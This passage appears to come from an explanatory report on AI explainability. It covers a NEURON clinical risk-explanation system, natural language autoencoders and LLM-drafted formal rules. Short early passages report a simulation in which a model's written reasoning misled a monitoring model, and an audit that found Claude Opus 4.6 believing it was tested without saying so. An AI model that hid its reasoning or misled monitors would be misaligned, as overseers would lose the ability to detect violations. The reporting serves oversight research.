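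Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Training a model to write explanations that readers like carries the same risk, because the explanations can become more appealing without becoming more faithful.

Written reasoning can also mislead a program that monitors a model. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's report on the model does not give the number of records or explain the difference. In other studies, access to the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

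### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also skip the written reasoning and translate a model's internal activity directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction closely matches the original activity.

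A close match shows that the description carries information about the activity. People may still take the wrong information from it, because the second copy could pick up cues in the wording that a person would miss. Training also does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested without mentioning it.

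Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic considers such tools urgent because, as models improve, more of their thinking may not appear in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic already monitors models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

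### NEURON

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, combine a language model with an ontology. Their system predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and explains the prediction in a short text. It works as follows:

1. It takes 18 clinical features for each patient, such as age, urine output and blood oxygen.
2. It looks up the patient's codes in SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology that arranges concepts from general to specific. It summarises their positions in that hierarchy as 32 numbers, and counts how many codes fall into each broad category.
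3. A machine-learning model predicts the risk of death from all of these inputs.
4. SHAP scores the inputs.
5. The system retrieves descriptions of the patient's SNOMED concepts, passages from the patient's notes, and facts from a hand-made knowledge base, such as the level at which a blood test becomes worrying.
6. Ordinary code lists the most important features with their values and effects, which leaves the language model less room for error.
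7. The language model combines everything into an overall interpretation.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the ontology improved the models' AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Across four types of model, the AUC rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77, and each gain was statistically significant. Even so, the model with the highest AUC identified only 18% of the patients who died, compared with 20% without the ontology.

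To evaluate the explanations, the researchers generated the text 30 times from the same patient's data and compared it with the SHAP scores written out in words. Because the patient's data stayed the same, the evaluation provides little evidence of how the quality varies between patients.

| Measure | SHAP | NEURON | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of important features, weighted by SHAP score | – | 0.942 | Calculation |
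| Features with the right name, value and direction | – | 0.718 | Calculation |
| Agreement with clinical knowledge | – | 0.683 | Comparison with written rules |
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 | Language model's rating |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 | Language model's rating |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 | Language model's rating |
| Help with making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 | Language model's rating |
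| Average of the four ratings | 0.558 | 0.807 | |

Only the two calculated measures test fidelity, and they test it against the SHAP scores instead of the model. If SHAP ranks the wrong features first, a text that repeats its ranking will still score well.

The coverage figure also excludes the 32 numbers from SNOMED. The system merges them into a single factor because they do not correspond to anything a reader would recognise. Part of the ontology's contribution to the prediction therefore goes unexplained, although symbolic knowledge was meant to make the system easier to understand.

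An explanation with high coverage can still include reasons beyond the recorded features. The printed example attributes a patient's low blood oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs, which none of the 18 clinical features records. The statement may be medically sound, but the tests cannot show whether it had anything to do with the prediction.

A second language model gave the four ratings that Chandrasekaran and colleagues call "human-aligned". No clinicians took part, though the researchers plan to survey them next. The two kinds of explanation were rated almost the same for faithfulness, and nearly all of NEURON's advantage came from its ratings for plausibility, usefulness and help with making sense of the case.

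The language model also kept adding information that was in none of its sources, despite explicit instructions not to. A smaller model sometimes stated that a patient was receiving dobutamine or dopamine when the record showed otherwise. Both drugs are among the 18 features, so the error gives the reader a false reason for the prediction. A program could catch it by comparing the text with the record, but could not so easily check the statement about fluid in the lungs.

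### Explanations with and without an ontology

NEURON's evaluation cannot show whether the ontology improved the explanations, because it did not test the same language model with the same scores but without SNOMED. Raters may have given NEURON higher ratings simply because they preferred prose to a list of numbers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which ontologies reduced language models' false statements, but that work did not test explanations of a predictive model.

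The closest comparison is the OCCAM experiment, where a language model's reports got higher ratings with an ontology than without one. But a program had built that ontology, and other language models did most of the rating.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a hand-built ontology makes a language model's explanations more faithful or helps people use them. It is therefore an open question whether language models make ontologies unnecessary for explanation.

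### Language models that draft rules

Language models could also reduce the work of writing symbolic knowledge. Rombach and colleagues propose this for industries such as drug manufacturing, where organisations maintain detailed regulations, procedures and process diagrams. One rule, for instance, is that the person who investigates a manufacturing fault must not also approve the remedy. People have already written and audited such rules, so the remaining task is to translate them into a form a program can enforce.

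Rombach and colleagues propose having a language model draft the formal rules from the regulations, then using symbolic methods to check that the drafts are consistent, complete and true to the regulations' intent. They say that doing this reliably is an open research problem.

Once the rules exist, they can also limit what a language model does. Suppose it has to classify a fault as minor, major or critical, and the company must notify the regulator of any critical fault. A program can reject any answer outside these three categories and check that a notification follows a critical rating, but it cannot verify that the fault was really critical. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods alone also cannot verify richer conditions, such as whether a remedy addresses the cause of a fault.

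This limit matters for explanations that rely on constraints. If a language model drafted a false rule, such as the earlier one about separated men, a consistency check would pass it as long as no other rule contradicted it. Experts would therefore still have to review the drafted rules, and using a language model saves work only if most of those rules are right.
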